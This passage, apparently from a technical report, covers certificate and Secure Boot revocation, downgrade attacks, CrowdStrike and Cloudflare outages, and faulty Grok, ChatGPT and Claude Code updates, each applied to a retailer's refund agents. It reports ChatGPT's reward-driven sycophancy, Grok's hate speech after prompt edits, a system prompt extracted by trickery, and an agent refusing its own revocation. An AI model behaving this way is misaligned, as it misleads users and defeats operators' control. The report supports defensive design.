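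From 4 August the intruder used the false certificate to intercept traffic to Google on a large scale. The status server's logs contained queries from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran, though Hoogstraaten and colleagues call this only a very rough guide to the number of people affected. On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user posted a warning he had seen in Chrome. The warning appeared because the certificate had failed an extra check that Google had built into Chrome for its own sites. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 50 days after the intruder had issued it.

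On 1 September DigiNotar reversed its status server's default, so that it answered "revoked" unless a serial number was on a list of known good certificates. This dealt with unrecorded certificates, but only for browsers that queried the server and received its answer. Hoogstraaten and colleagues also found that the software might have been able to issue a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a legitimate one, differing only in its public key. A list of serial numbers could not distinguish two such certificates.

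Investigators could not determine from the logs what the intruder had done, because DigiNotar stored the logs on servers he had compromised and he had tampered with them. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more.

### Removing the trust anchor

The browser makers had no way to list the bad certificates, so they stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's. Nightingale (2011), in *Fraudulent \*.google.com Certificate*, announced new versions of Firefox that would do this and told existing users to expect an update notice within 24 to 48 hours. Microsoft also removed DigiNotar's root certificates from its trusted list, according to US-CERT's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011).

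Deleting the root was not enough. Authorities sometimes sign one another's certificates, so a browser could still trace a cross-signed DigiNotar certificate to another root it trusted. In an advisory of 6 September, Mozilla (2011) explicitly distrusted the DigiNotar root and several intermediate certificates, so that Firefox would reject them whichever route it followed. Frantzen reported in *More DigiNotar intermediate certificates blocklisted at Microsoft* that Microsoft needed a further update for the same reason.

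The change confused some Firefox users, who updated and found DigiNotar still in their list of certificates. Firefox needed the entry to recognise and refuse DigiNotar. The retailer could make the mistake of simply deleting a stolen key from its agents' list of trusted signers. The agents would still accept the stolen key if another trusted key vouched for it.

Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government under a separate government root. The government's security team had asked for the exemption and believed that the intruder had not reached those certificates. Within days, the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla removed the exemption (Mozilla, *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up*, 2011). Fox-IT later confirmed that the intruder had compromised the server that issued the government certificates.

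Browser makers withdrew their trust in DigiNotar in about a week, but its customers took much longer to replace their certificates. Many of the certificates were still in use when a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Its government certificates remained unrevoked until 28 September, and most of its other public certificates until 1 November. The Dutch tax administration kept some after that, with extra precautions. Users who had not updated their browsers remained exposed throughout, because the decision to distrust DigiNotar could reach them only in an update.

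### Expiry as a substitute for revocation

In 2025 the industry largely stopped querying authorities for a certificate's status. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August and now publishes revocation information only in lists. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because even an authority that doesn't keep records of visitors' queries might retain them by accident or under legal compulsion. The service also took considerable resources to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak.

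Let's Encrypt timed the shutdown of its OCSP service so that no valid certificate would point to a dead server. It stopped putting the service's address into certificates on 7 May 2025, according to *Removing OCSP URLs from Certificates* (lenaunderwood, 2025), a notice on its support forum. Its certificates lasted 90 days, so every one with the address had expired by 6 August. Google Trust Services postponed its own shutdown to 1 May 2026 because some users needed more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

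The shutdown also ended a possible fix for soft-fail, the "Must-Staple" marker. An authority could add it to a certificate so that browsers would reject the certificate unless it arrived with a fresh status answer. The check then failed closed and needed no separate connection that an attacker could block. Let's Encrypt dropped support for the marker in January 2025.

The industry is making certificates expire sooner instead of relying on status checks. The CA/Browser Forum, in which authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 in stages. All four browser makers that voted were in favour, as were 25 authorities, and five authorities abstained. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that revocation works only if someone notices the problem, the authority revokes the certificate in time, and the browser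 receives the update. Expiry requires only that the browser check the certificate's date against its clock. This is the implicit revocation that Samuel and colleagues recommended for software updates.

The dates below come from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority, and from two Let's Encrypt announcements, *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) and *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026).

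| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime for all authorities | Let's Encrypt's default |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 90 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| From 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| By 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

If a thief steals a key at a random moment in its certificate's life, the certificate has on average half its lifetime left. For certificates with the maximum lifetime, that average falls from 199 days to about 24. Let's Encrypt also offers 160-hour certificates, which would have an average of 80 hours left. In *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, McPherrin (2026) presents these as a way to rely less on revocation, but says that Let's Encrypt has no plans to make them the default because not every operator has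 automated renewal.

That caution is reasonable, since expiry always fails closed. If a website tries to renew its 160-hour certificate halfway through and fails, it has 80 hours to fix the problem before browsers reject the certificate, whether the fault is in its own script or with the authority. The operator must also create a new key at each renewal. Otherwise, a thief who has the old key can download the new certificate, which the server sends to every visitor, and use it immediately.

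Short certificate lifetimes do little against an attacker who can use an authority's signing keys. DigiNotar's intruder could have issued new certificates for as long as he had access to the keys. Short lifetimes also don't help a site whose address an attacker has taken over, because he can pass an authority's check and obtain his own certificates. The Forum's ballot addresses part of this by reducing how long an authority may reuse an old check of who controls an address, from 398 days to 10.

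Even 160 hours is a long time for refunds. If one copy of the agent kept its $500 authority for that long, it would put $4.3 million at risk, so the retailer would want credentials that last minutes.

### Secure Boot's forbidden list

A PC has to determine which software to trust before it has a network connection. When someone switches it on, it first runs the firmware, which the manufacturer stores in a chip on the mainboard. The firmware starts a boot loader, which starts the operating system. Malicious software that replaces the boot loader runs before the operating system's defences do.

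Secure Boot makes the firmware check the boot loader's signature before running it. The firmware stores a list of trusted certificates, called db, and a list of forbidden software, called dbx. The forbidden list takes precedence, so the firmware refuses to start a boot loader whose hash is on it, even if the signature is valid. On most PCs, Microsoft signs additions to this list and the operating system delivers them. The check needs no network connection, so the firmware never accepts a boot loader because a revocation query went unanswered. But an attacker who controls the operating system can hold back additions, and the firmware will keep using the list it has.

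The list can also hold very little, typically 32 kilobytes. In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the boot loader that most Linux distributions use. Each distribution had its own builds of GRUB, and many of them were vulnerable. Blocking them added three certificates and 150 hashes to the list, which took up about 10 kilobytes. Two or three more flaws like it would have filled the list.

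Linux developers and Microsoft responded with Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), a scheme based on generation numbers. Each build lists its components and a generation number for each. When developers fix a serious flaw in GRUB, they raise its number, say from 3 to 4. The computer stores the minimum number allowed for each component, and shim, a small first-stage loader that Microsoft signs for Linux distributions, blocks anything lower. Because the generation number is an epoch, a single entry, "GRUB, at least 4", rules out every older build, including ones nobody has catalogued.

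Raising the minimum can also block builds that people still need. In August 2024 a Windows update raised it to block old, vulnerable Linux boot loaders. Microsoft meant to skip PCs on which the owner had installed Linux alongside Windows, but its detection missed some of them. Those PCs could still start Windows but not Linux. Owners had to switch off Secure Boot, delete the stored minimum from within Linux and switch Secure Boot back on. Microsoft left the setting out of the following month's update.

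The revocation was genuine and addressed real flaws. The trouble arose because Microsoft raised the minimum, but the Linux distributions and the owners had to supply software that met it. A retailer could stop its own agents in the same way if its security team raises the minimum policy version before another department releases the new policy.

### Old components on an "up-to-date" machine

An old version of signed software stays usable until someone revokes it. SafeBreach's *Windows Downdate* (2024) describes how, in 2023, the malware BlackLotus replaced the Windows boot manager with an earlier version that had a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw, but the earlier version still had a valid signature. Revoking it would also have disabled recovery discs and backups that contained it, so Microsoft introduced the revocation in stages and left it optional at first.

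Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, then looked for the same weakness in the rest of Windows. At the Black Hat conference in August 2024, he showed that an attacker could take over the Windows Update process and use it to return important components to old versions, bringing back flaws Microsoft had already fixed. Windows still showed the machine as fully updated, according to Notebookcheck's *Old is new*.

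The report was worthless because it depended on the process the attacker had taken over. An agent that relies on its update log to report "policy version 8 installed" would have the same weakness.

SC Magazine reported that Microsoft had no patch ready when Leviev presented his work. Microsoft later fixed the update process and offered administrators a signed policy that blocks outdated versions of some protected Windows components. Administrators could also lock the policy into the firmware so that an attacker could not simply delete it. The lock also prevents the owner from starting the PC from old recovery media or easily undoing the change.

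### Replacing the certificates of 2011

Secure Boot's trusted certificates also expire. Most PCs sold since 2012 relied on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011, which expired in June and October 2026. Microsoft issued replacements in 2023 and has been adding them to existing machines through Windows updates.

The firmware must trust the new certificate before the PC switches to a boot manager signed under it, and the PC must switch before anyone forbids the old certificate. If the old certificate is forbidden first, the PC won't start. Microsoft can't authorise every step itself, because replacing the certificate that controls who may change the two lists requires a signature from the PC's manufacturer. In TUF, by contrast, the holders of the current root keys approve their own successors.

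A PC that missed the replacement certificates still starts, because firmware generally ignores the expiry dates of the old ones. But it can't accept boot manager fixes or additions to the forbidden list that depend on the new certificates, so it keeps only the protections it already had. Nothing on the screen suggests a problem, whereas a website with an expired certificate loses its visitors the same day, which alerts its operator.

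### When the algorithm fails

Every recovery so far has depended on a signature that could still be trusted. Mozilla could distrust DigiNotar because Firefox trusted Mozilla's updates, and Microsoft could forbid a boot loader because the firmware trusted Microsoft's key. If a signature algorithm fails, an attacker can forge signatures without stealing the keys, so revoking individual keys is pointless. The attacker can also forge a revocation list that passes the same checks as a real one, and can put any date on a forged certificate.

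The statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December has made such a failure a practical concern. The weaknesses they found are in the underlying mathematics, so software fixes will not remove them. The companies name no algorithms, do not disclose whether signature schemes are affected, and see no immediate threat to the public. They have nevertheless brought forward their own transition to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Three days before, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Microsoft, Google and Apple had supported the US government's call for a faster transition.

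The Forum had listed faster retirement of algorithms among the benefits of shorter certificate lifetimes. Browsers can't reject an algorithm without cutting off the sites that still use it, so they have to wait for those sites to change. If every certificate authority had stopped using an algorithm on 5 December 2026, certificates issued with it that day could have lasted until late June 2027 under the 200-day limit, but only until late January under the 47-day limit. Root certificates last much longer, and browser makers have to replace them separately.

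Firmware is harder to change. A PC can store a certificate that uses a new algorithm, but the certificate is useless unless the firmware contains the code to check it, and many old machines will never get that code.

The retailer's agents are closer to browsers in this respect. The retailer can update the software on all 20 copies to support a second signature scheme, sign each policy under both schemes for a while, and then require the new signature. The last step is what protects the agents, because a copy that still accepts either signature will accept a policy forged under the weaker scheme.

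The new scheme may also need to be replaced eventually. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any production systems.

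## Genuine rule updates that caused outages at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

A valid signature doesn't show that a rule works. CrowdStrike sells software that protects company computers, and Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for websites. Both send out new security rules many times a day, and between 2024 and 2026 both made changes that caused outages. No attacker was involved. The companies' own staff and systems made the changes through the usual channels, so checking signatures and version numbers would not have stopped any of them.

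### CrowdStrike's fast route for detection rules

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs on each protected computer and looks for signs of attack. Part of it is a driver in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike therefore released the sensor's code in stages. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company tested each release, ran it on its own computers, gave it to early adopters and only then offered it to everyone. Customers could stay one or two releases behind.

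CrowdStrike released detection rules by a faster route because they were meant to catch new attack techniques quickly. It classed them as configuration data, not code. It sent them out 10 to 12 times a day, according to congressional testimony reported in CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. Once an automatic validator had checked an update, CrowdStrike sent it to all customers at once. Customers who had chosen to stay a release behind on code still received the newest rules, which the driver interpreted inside the kernel.

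In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template for rules about named pipes, a channel that Windows programs use to exchange data. The template defined 21 fields for a rule to match, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed for almost five months because the test rules and the first live rules all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

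On 19 July at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more of these rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator checked the rule against the template's definition, which listed 21 fields, and approved it. On customers' machines, the sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It treated the data beyond the end of the list as a memory address, and Windows crashed.

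CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reports that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, including machines at airlines, banks and healthcare providers.

The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the file, but the others already had it on their disks. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in start-up to catch malware that also starts early, so a machine could crash again before it downloaded the correction. Technicians had to delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find that machine's recovery key and type it in, as TechInformed describes. About 99 per cent of the sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage began. A refund agent could get stuck the same way if it has to load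 its policy before it can fetch a new one.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check for reads beyond the end of the list, and began testing every field with a specific value. It now releases new rules to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, waiting at each stage. By July 2025 the sensor could also detect repeated crashes and switch the system into a safe mode, according to CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO*.

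### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare had caused a similar outage in 2019. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes a 27-minute outage in which a firewall rule overloaded processors across the network and cut off about 80 per cent of traffic. The rule was in a trial mode that blocked nothing, but the servers still had to run it. Cloudflare already released software in stages, and it promised to do the same with firewall rules, except during active attacks. Six years later, other configuration changes were still reaching the whole network within seconds.

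One of these updates was a file for Cloudflare's bot detection, which scores each request by how likely it is to come from a program. The file lists the traits the scoring model considers. A database query rebuilt it every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC that day. The query began returning duplicate entries, and the file grew to more than 200 traits.

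Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time. The newer one reserved memory for 200 traits, far more than the 60 or so in use, and crashed when the file exceeded that limit. The older one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away real visitors.

Customers began seeing errors at 11:28. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped generating the file, and at 14:30 they distributed an earlier version, which ended the main outage after about three hours. The last services recovered at 17:06. Prince says it was Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 and stopped most of its core traffic.

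The outage also disabled controls that customers needed. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard. Cloudflare Access, which controls who may enter a company's internal systems, rejected new logins but let existing sessions continue. Changes to its rules either failed or spread very slowly, so a company might have been unable to shut out a dismissed employee that morning.

### Switching off a test rule

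On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was increasing the amount of each request that its firewall could examine from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. It released this change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched the tool off. They made this second change through Cloudflare's global configuration system, which didn't release changes gradually (Cloudflare, 2025).

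The engineers used a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems. They had used it before, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules. The software skipped the rule correctly. Because of a bug that had been in the code for years, it then tried to process the results the rule would have produced, and stopped with an error.

The change took effect at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. The affected customers accounted for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal at 09:12, after 25 minutes.

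Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a reliability blog post, still favours killswitches, because systems will always behave unexpectedly and operators need ways to adjust them while they run. But withdrawing a rule is itself a change that can fail. If the retailer has only used its killswitch on refund caps, it doesn't know what will happen when it switches off the rule that calls the fraud check.

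### A repair programme with its own outage

Two weeks later Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) promised three improvements by the end of March 2026. The company would release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software. It would decide how each system should behave when something it depends on fails. It would also improve emergency access, because in both outages its own security systems had kept engineers from the tools they needed. This had also happened in 2019, when some engineers had lost access because they rarely used the internal control panel.

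The programme itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which was automating the removal of blocks they no longer wanted there. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that a new clean-up program requested the blocks marked for deletion but left the marker's value empty, so the server returned every block and the program started deleting them all.

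The program withdrew the blocks gradually, so it had withdrawn only about 1,100 of the 4,306 when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Engineers restored the last of the withdrawn blocks at 23:03 UTC, more than four hours later. Cloudflare was building a system for quickly restoring a saved good state, but it was not yet in use. The retailer could make the same mistake with a command that revokes one agent's tokens, if the server treats a blank name as meaning every agent.

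By May 2026 Cloudflare had declared the programme complete. Most internal configuration changes now go out in stages through a tool called Snapstone, which monitors for errors and reverses faulty changes automatically. If a system can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. If there isn't one, it fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare also set up backup logins for 18 important services and rehearsed their use with more than 200 employees on 7 April.

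### How slowly to lower the refund cap

Staging delays urgent changes. Suppose the retailer gives the $50 cap to one copy of the refund agent for an hour, then to four copies for the next four hours, and then to all 20. In the first hour, 19 copies decide 60 refunds each under the old cap, and in the next four hours, 16 copies decide 240 each. Those 4,980 refunds add $2.24 million in exposure.

Sending version 8 to all the copies at once avoids this, but any fault then affects all of them. The table compares these two plans and a short trial on one copy. The last two columns show how many refunds would fail if version 8 wrongly blocked every refund and the retailer withdrew it after three minutes or two hours.

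| Release plan | Refunds decided under the old cap | Extra exposure | Failed refunds, fault lasts 3 minutes | Failed refunds, fault lasts 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 copies at once | 0 | $0 | 60 | 2,400 |
| One copy for 5 minutes, then all | 95 | $42,750 | 3 | 2,305 |
| One copy for 1 hour, four for 4 hours, then all | 4,980 | $2,241,000 | 3 | 300 |

The five-minute trial seems best for an urgent cut. It would probably have caught the CrowdStrike fault, which crashed a machine at its next named-pipe event, and Cloudflare's fault of 5 December, which set off automatic alerts within three minutes. It would miss a rule that wrongly refuses only a rare kind of claim.

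It might also miss the mistyped $5,000 cap, because nothing crashes and the refunds go through. If all 20 copies had that cap for 25 minutes, the retailer could lose up to $2.25 million more than under the $500 cap, about as much as it could lose by releasing the correct version slowly. If only one copy had it, the extra loss would be at most $112,500. Raising a cap is rarely urgent, so the retailer can test increases for longer, and some agent designs have separate procedures for tightening and loosening constraints.

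### Remedies that can bring back the old cap

Operators need to be able to restore an earlier version after a faulty release, but after a security fix they need to stop attackers from restoring the vulnerable one. *Design for Recovery*, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, describes this as a trade-off between reliability and security. Every remedy the retailer might adopt involves this trade-off.

The retailer could test a few caps in advance, say $500, $200, $50 and $0, so that in an emergency someone only has to select one. The tests would have to use the same enforcement software as the live copies, since CrowdStrike's validator approved a rule that the sensor could not run. But if $500 remains an option, anyone who gains control of the selection can restore it with a new, valid instruction, which version checks will accept. The emergency control should therefore only be able to lower the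 cap.

Keeping a last known good version is riskier for the retailer than for Cloudflare. A slightly outdated list of bot traits does little harm, but version 7 is the policy the retailer is trying to withdraw. If each copy returns to version 7 whenever version 8 fails to load, an attacker who can damage the new file in transit gets the $500 cap without sending an old file. The retailer could instead have the copies fall back on a tested policy with a $50 cap. But an old rule is still better than none. Joyner and colleagues recommend that servers keep using their latest local copy of a revocation list instead of failing open.

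Joyner and colleagues describe a stored minimum version, like the one in Secure Boot, that operators raise only in the release after a security fix, once the fix has proved stable. Until then, operators can undo the fix if it is faulty, but so can an attacker who is able to install old releases, even if the fix works. If the retailer raises the minimum to 8 immediately, it prevents that attack, but it then has to sign a version 9 if version 8 is faulty. If version 8 blocks all refunds and reaching the second signer takes half an hour, 600 customers go without refunds.

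Limiting rollback to one version doesn't stop an attacker from reaching older ones. If version 9 permits a return to version 8, and version 8 permits a return to version 7, the attacker can go back one version at a time. Joyner and colleagues call this "unzipping" and prevent it by storing the minimum allowed version outside the releases, so that installing an older release doesn't lower it.

Each copy could also validate a new policy before loading it. It could reject any cap above $1,000, which would catch the mistyped $5,000, and check that the new rule allows a test refund of $40 and blocks one of $60. But a copy that rejects a policy keeps the old one, so it has to report the rejection to the retailer, which must treat that copy as still on version 7. An attacker who can make the validation fail can prevent the copy from updating.

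Google's engineers suggest a similar check for revocation lists, in which a server refuses any list that revokes its own credentials. A list that revokes every server then has no effect, and the engineers calculate that at least half the machines survive any single update. This defends well against sabotage or a mistake like Cloudflare's in February. It would be dangerous for an agent, because a hijacked copy could refuse its own revocation. The payment service should enforce the revocation instead.

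After its February outage, Cloudflare planned a circuit breaker that stops unusually fast or broad withdrawals. The retailer would need a way to override such a breaker, because the breaker would treat revoking all 20 tokens after a key theft as the same fault.

Emergency changes need a route that still works during an outage. Joyner and colleagues recommend using the normal delivery system at full speed, because people rarely use a separate one and can't be sure that it works. Cloudflare mostly had trouble logging in, and logging in does require a route that doesn't depend on the failed system. The retailer can therefore give its staff a backup login to the normal release system. In an emergency, staff should skip only the waiting periods and keep the signatures, version checks and validation. Otherwise, a thief with the backup login could reinstall version 7.

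An emergency measure can also put old software back into service. During the November outage, Cloudflare's engineers moved Access and a storage service to an earlier version of the traffic software. This reduced the errors, but an earlier version may lack recent security fixes, so someone has to reverse the move afterwards.

According to VentureBeat, CrowdStrike's customers can now delay new rules or pin a version, staying on it until they choose to move. This protects them from a faulty update, but heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out that delay also has risks. If the retailer lets its departments pin policies, each pin should expire automatically, because a forgotten pin on version 7 has the same effect as a freeze attack.

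## Changes to the instructions and models behind Grok and ChatGPT in 2025

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare wrote rules for software that crashed when it could not handle one. A chatbot's instructions are ordinary text, so adding a harmful sentence changes its answers without crashing it. This happened three times in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a related failure in April of that year, mainly because of a change to the model itself.

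The Grok incidents all involved the system prompt, the text a company puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. The system prompt corresponds to the refund agent's instructions without an enforcement point.

### Two edits by xAI employees

In February 2025, a user of Elon Musk's social network X asked Grok to print the instructions it followed when looking for the site's biggest spreader of disinformation. According to eWeek, the instructions included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. He said an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

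xAI did have reviewers, but Babuschkin said they missed the line. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) adds that they reportedly missed it before a larger update went live.

xAI did not say when the edit took effect. Users reported it over the weekend of 22 and 23 February. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced the behaviour once and found that Grok was naming Trump again by Sunday morning. Babuschkin said xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that the system was working as it should because users could see the prompt.

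At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, an employee made another unapproved change to Grok. Grok began telling users about an alleged genocide of white South Africans, which South Africa's government strongly denies, even when they had asked about baseball or video games. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true, and Grok replied about the alleged genocide. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the answers, because they kept making nearly identical points and chatbot answers normally vary.

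Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the behaviour lasted several hours. xAI explained it late on Thursday. This time the employee had avoided review, rather than making an edit that reviewers overlooked. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quoted xAI as writing that its process for prompt changes "was circumvented". xAI did not disclose how.

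The company promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also planned a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

### Retired instructions in a new update

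The July incident began with an ordinary software update. xAI (2025) says that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it changed code that runs before the model in the @grok bot, which replies to posts on X. As a result, the bot's prompt included a set of instructions that xAI had stopped using but had left in the code.

One of these instructions described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok reinforce the views already in a thread, including hate speech. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a barrage of antisemitic stereotypes from Grok.

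xAI's staff noticed the responses on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. They found the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt and testing what changes. They then deleted the old instructions, reran simulations of the threads that had gone wrong, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. Other services using Grok's models were unaffected.

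Some observers doubted that the prompt was the whole explanation. *13 posts tagged “xai”* (Willison, 2026), a collection of posts by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into racism. If Bicking is right, Grok's weights lacked the resistance to such changes that other models have, and deleting the lines from the prompt did not add it.

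The effects of the instructions also remained on the web after xAI removed the instructions. Days later, users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. xAI had to add a line to the prompt telling the model not to rely on outside sources about its identity.

If the retailer kept its refund cap only in the agents' instructions, a similar update could restore the $500 limit on all 20 copies. The agents could then refund up to $8.64 million more over 16 hours than the $50 cap allows. A payment service that enforced the $50 cap itself would prevent this loss.

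### ChatGPT's quick fix and slow rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI traced this mainly to training, in which reward signals score the model's answers and make high-scoring ones more likely. It had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

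OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it, so the trial did not reveal the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to go ahead.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. On Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The prompt edit therefore came at least a day before the old model was fully restored. OpenAI's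 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The original prompt may also have contributed. Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects". A leaked copy of the prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Fortune (2025) reported that the leak came from a hacker who said he had tricked ChatGPT into revealing its prompt.

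The retailer might face the same delay if a new model made its refund agents so agreeable that they approved every claim. During a 24-hour rollback, the 20 copies could pay out $14.4 million in false claims under a $500 cap, or $1.44 million under a $50 cap. It would therefore make sense to lower the cap at the payment service first, then edit the instructions, then replace the model.

### A length limit in Claude Code

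A change to Anthropic's coding agent in 2026 caused subtler damage. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so when Anthropic released it on 16 April, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. While investigating complaints from users, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

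Two earlier changes had made the complaints hard to interpret. In March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a separate bug made Claude Code repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague decline.

The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews. When Anthropic later repeated the automated review on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and releases changes gradually if they might make the agent less capable.

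### Testing two safeguards

A retailer worried by these incidents might require a second signature on every change, as in TUF's threshold signatures, and have its agents refuse old versions. The table shows whether each safeguard would have stopped the incidents.

| Incident | Second required signature | Refusal of old versions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Only if the second signer noticed the line | No |
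| Grok, May 2025 | Yes, if the servers checked for it | No |
| Grok, July 2025 | Probably not | Only if each block of instructions had its own version number |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Only if a doubtful tester had to sign | No |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Probably not | No |

In May xAI had a review process, but its servers evidently accepted a prompt that had not been through it. If the servers had required two signatures before loading a prompt, the employee would have needed a colleague's signature, or enough access to disable the check, to put the edit into service.

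The February edit did go through review. Someone who approved the larger update without reading every line would also have signed that update if a signature had been required. Requiring a separate signature for the prompt and showing the signer exactly which words had changed would have made the edit much harder to miss.

In July, code outside the main prompt added old lines to it. Even if xAI had required two valid signatures on the prompt file, the code would still have added those lines afterwards. A check on the finished prompt, just before it reached the model, could have caught them. But a finished prompt also contains the user's post, which nobody can sign in advance, so the check would have to separate the fixed instructions from the rest.

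Checking version numbers only on whole releases would have left a similar gap, because the July update was a new release that contained old instructions. To reject those instructions, xAI would have needed to number each block of instructions separately and store the lowest version it would accept for each. Deleting retired instructions from the code is simpler, and xAI did this after the incident.

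OpenAI's managers approved the ChatGPT update despite knowing about the testers' doubts. Requiring a second manager's signature would therefore probably not have stopped the update, but requiring the testers' signature might have. OpenAI has since moved in this direction by committing to block launches over behaviour problems even when its measurements look good.

Strictly refusing old versions would also have slowed the repair of ChatGPT, because OpenAI would have had to reissue the earlier model under a new version number.

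### Published prompts

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, so people could inspect them when Grok misbehaved in July. On 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about a published instruction to assume that the media were biased. Willison at first suspected this instruction and another that encouraged well-supported but politically incorrect claims.

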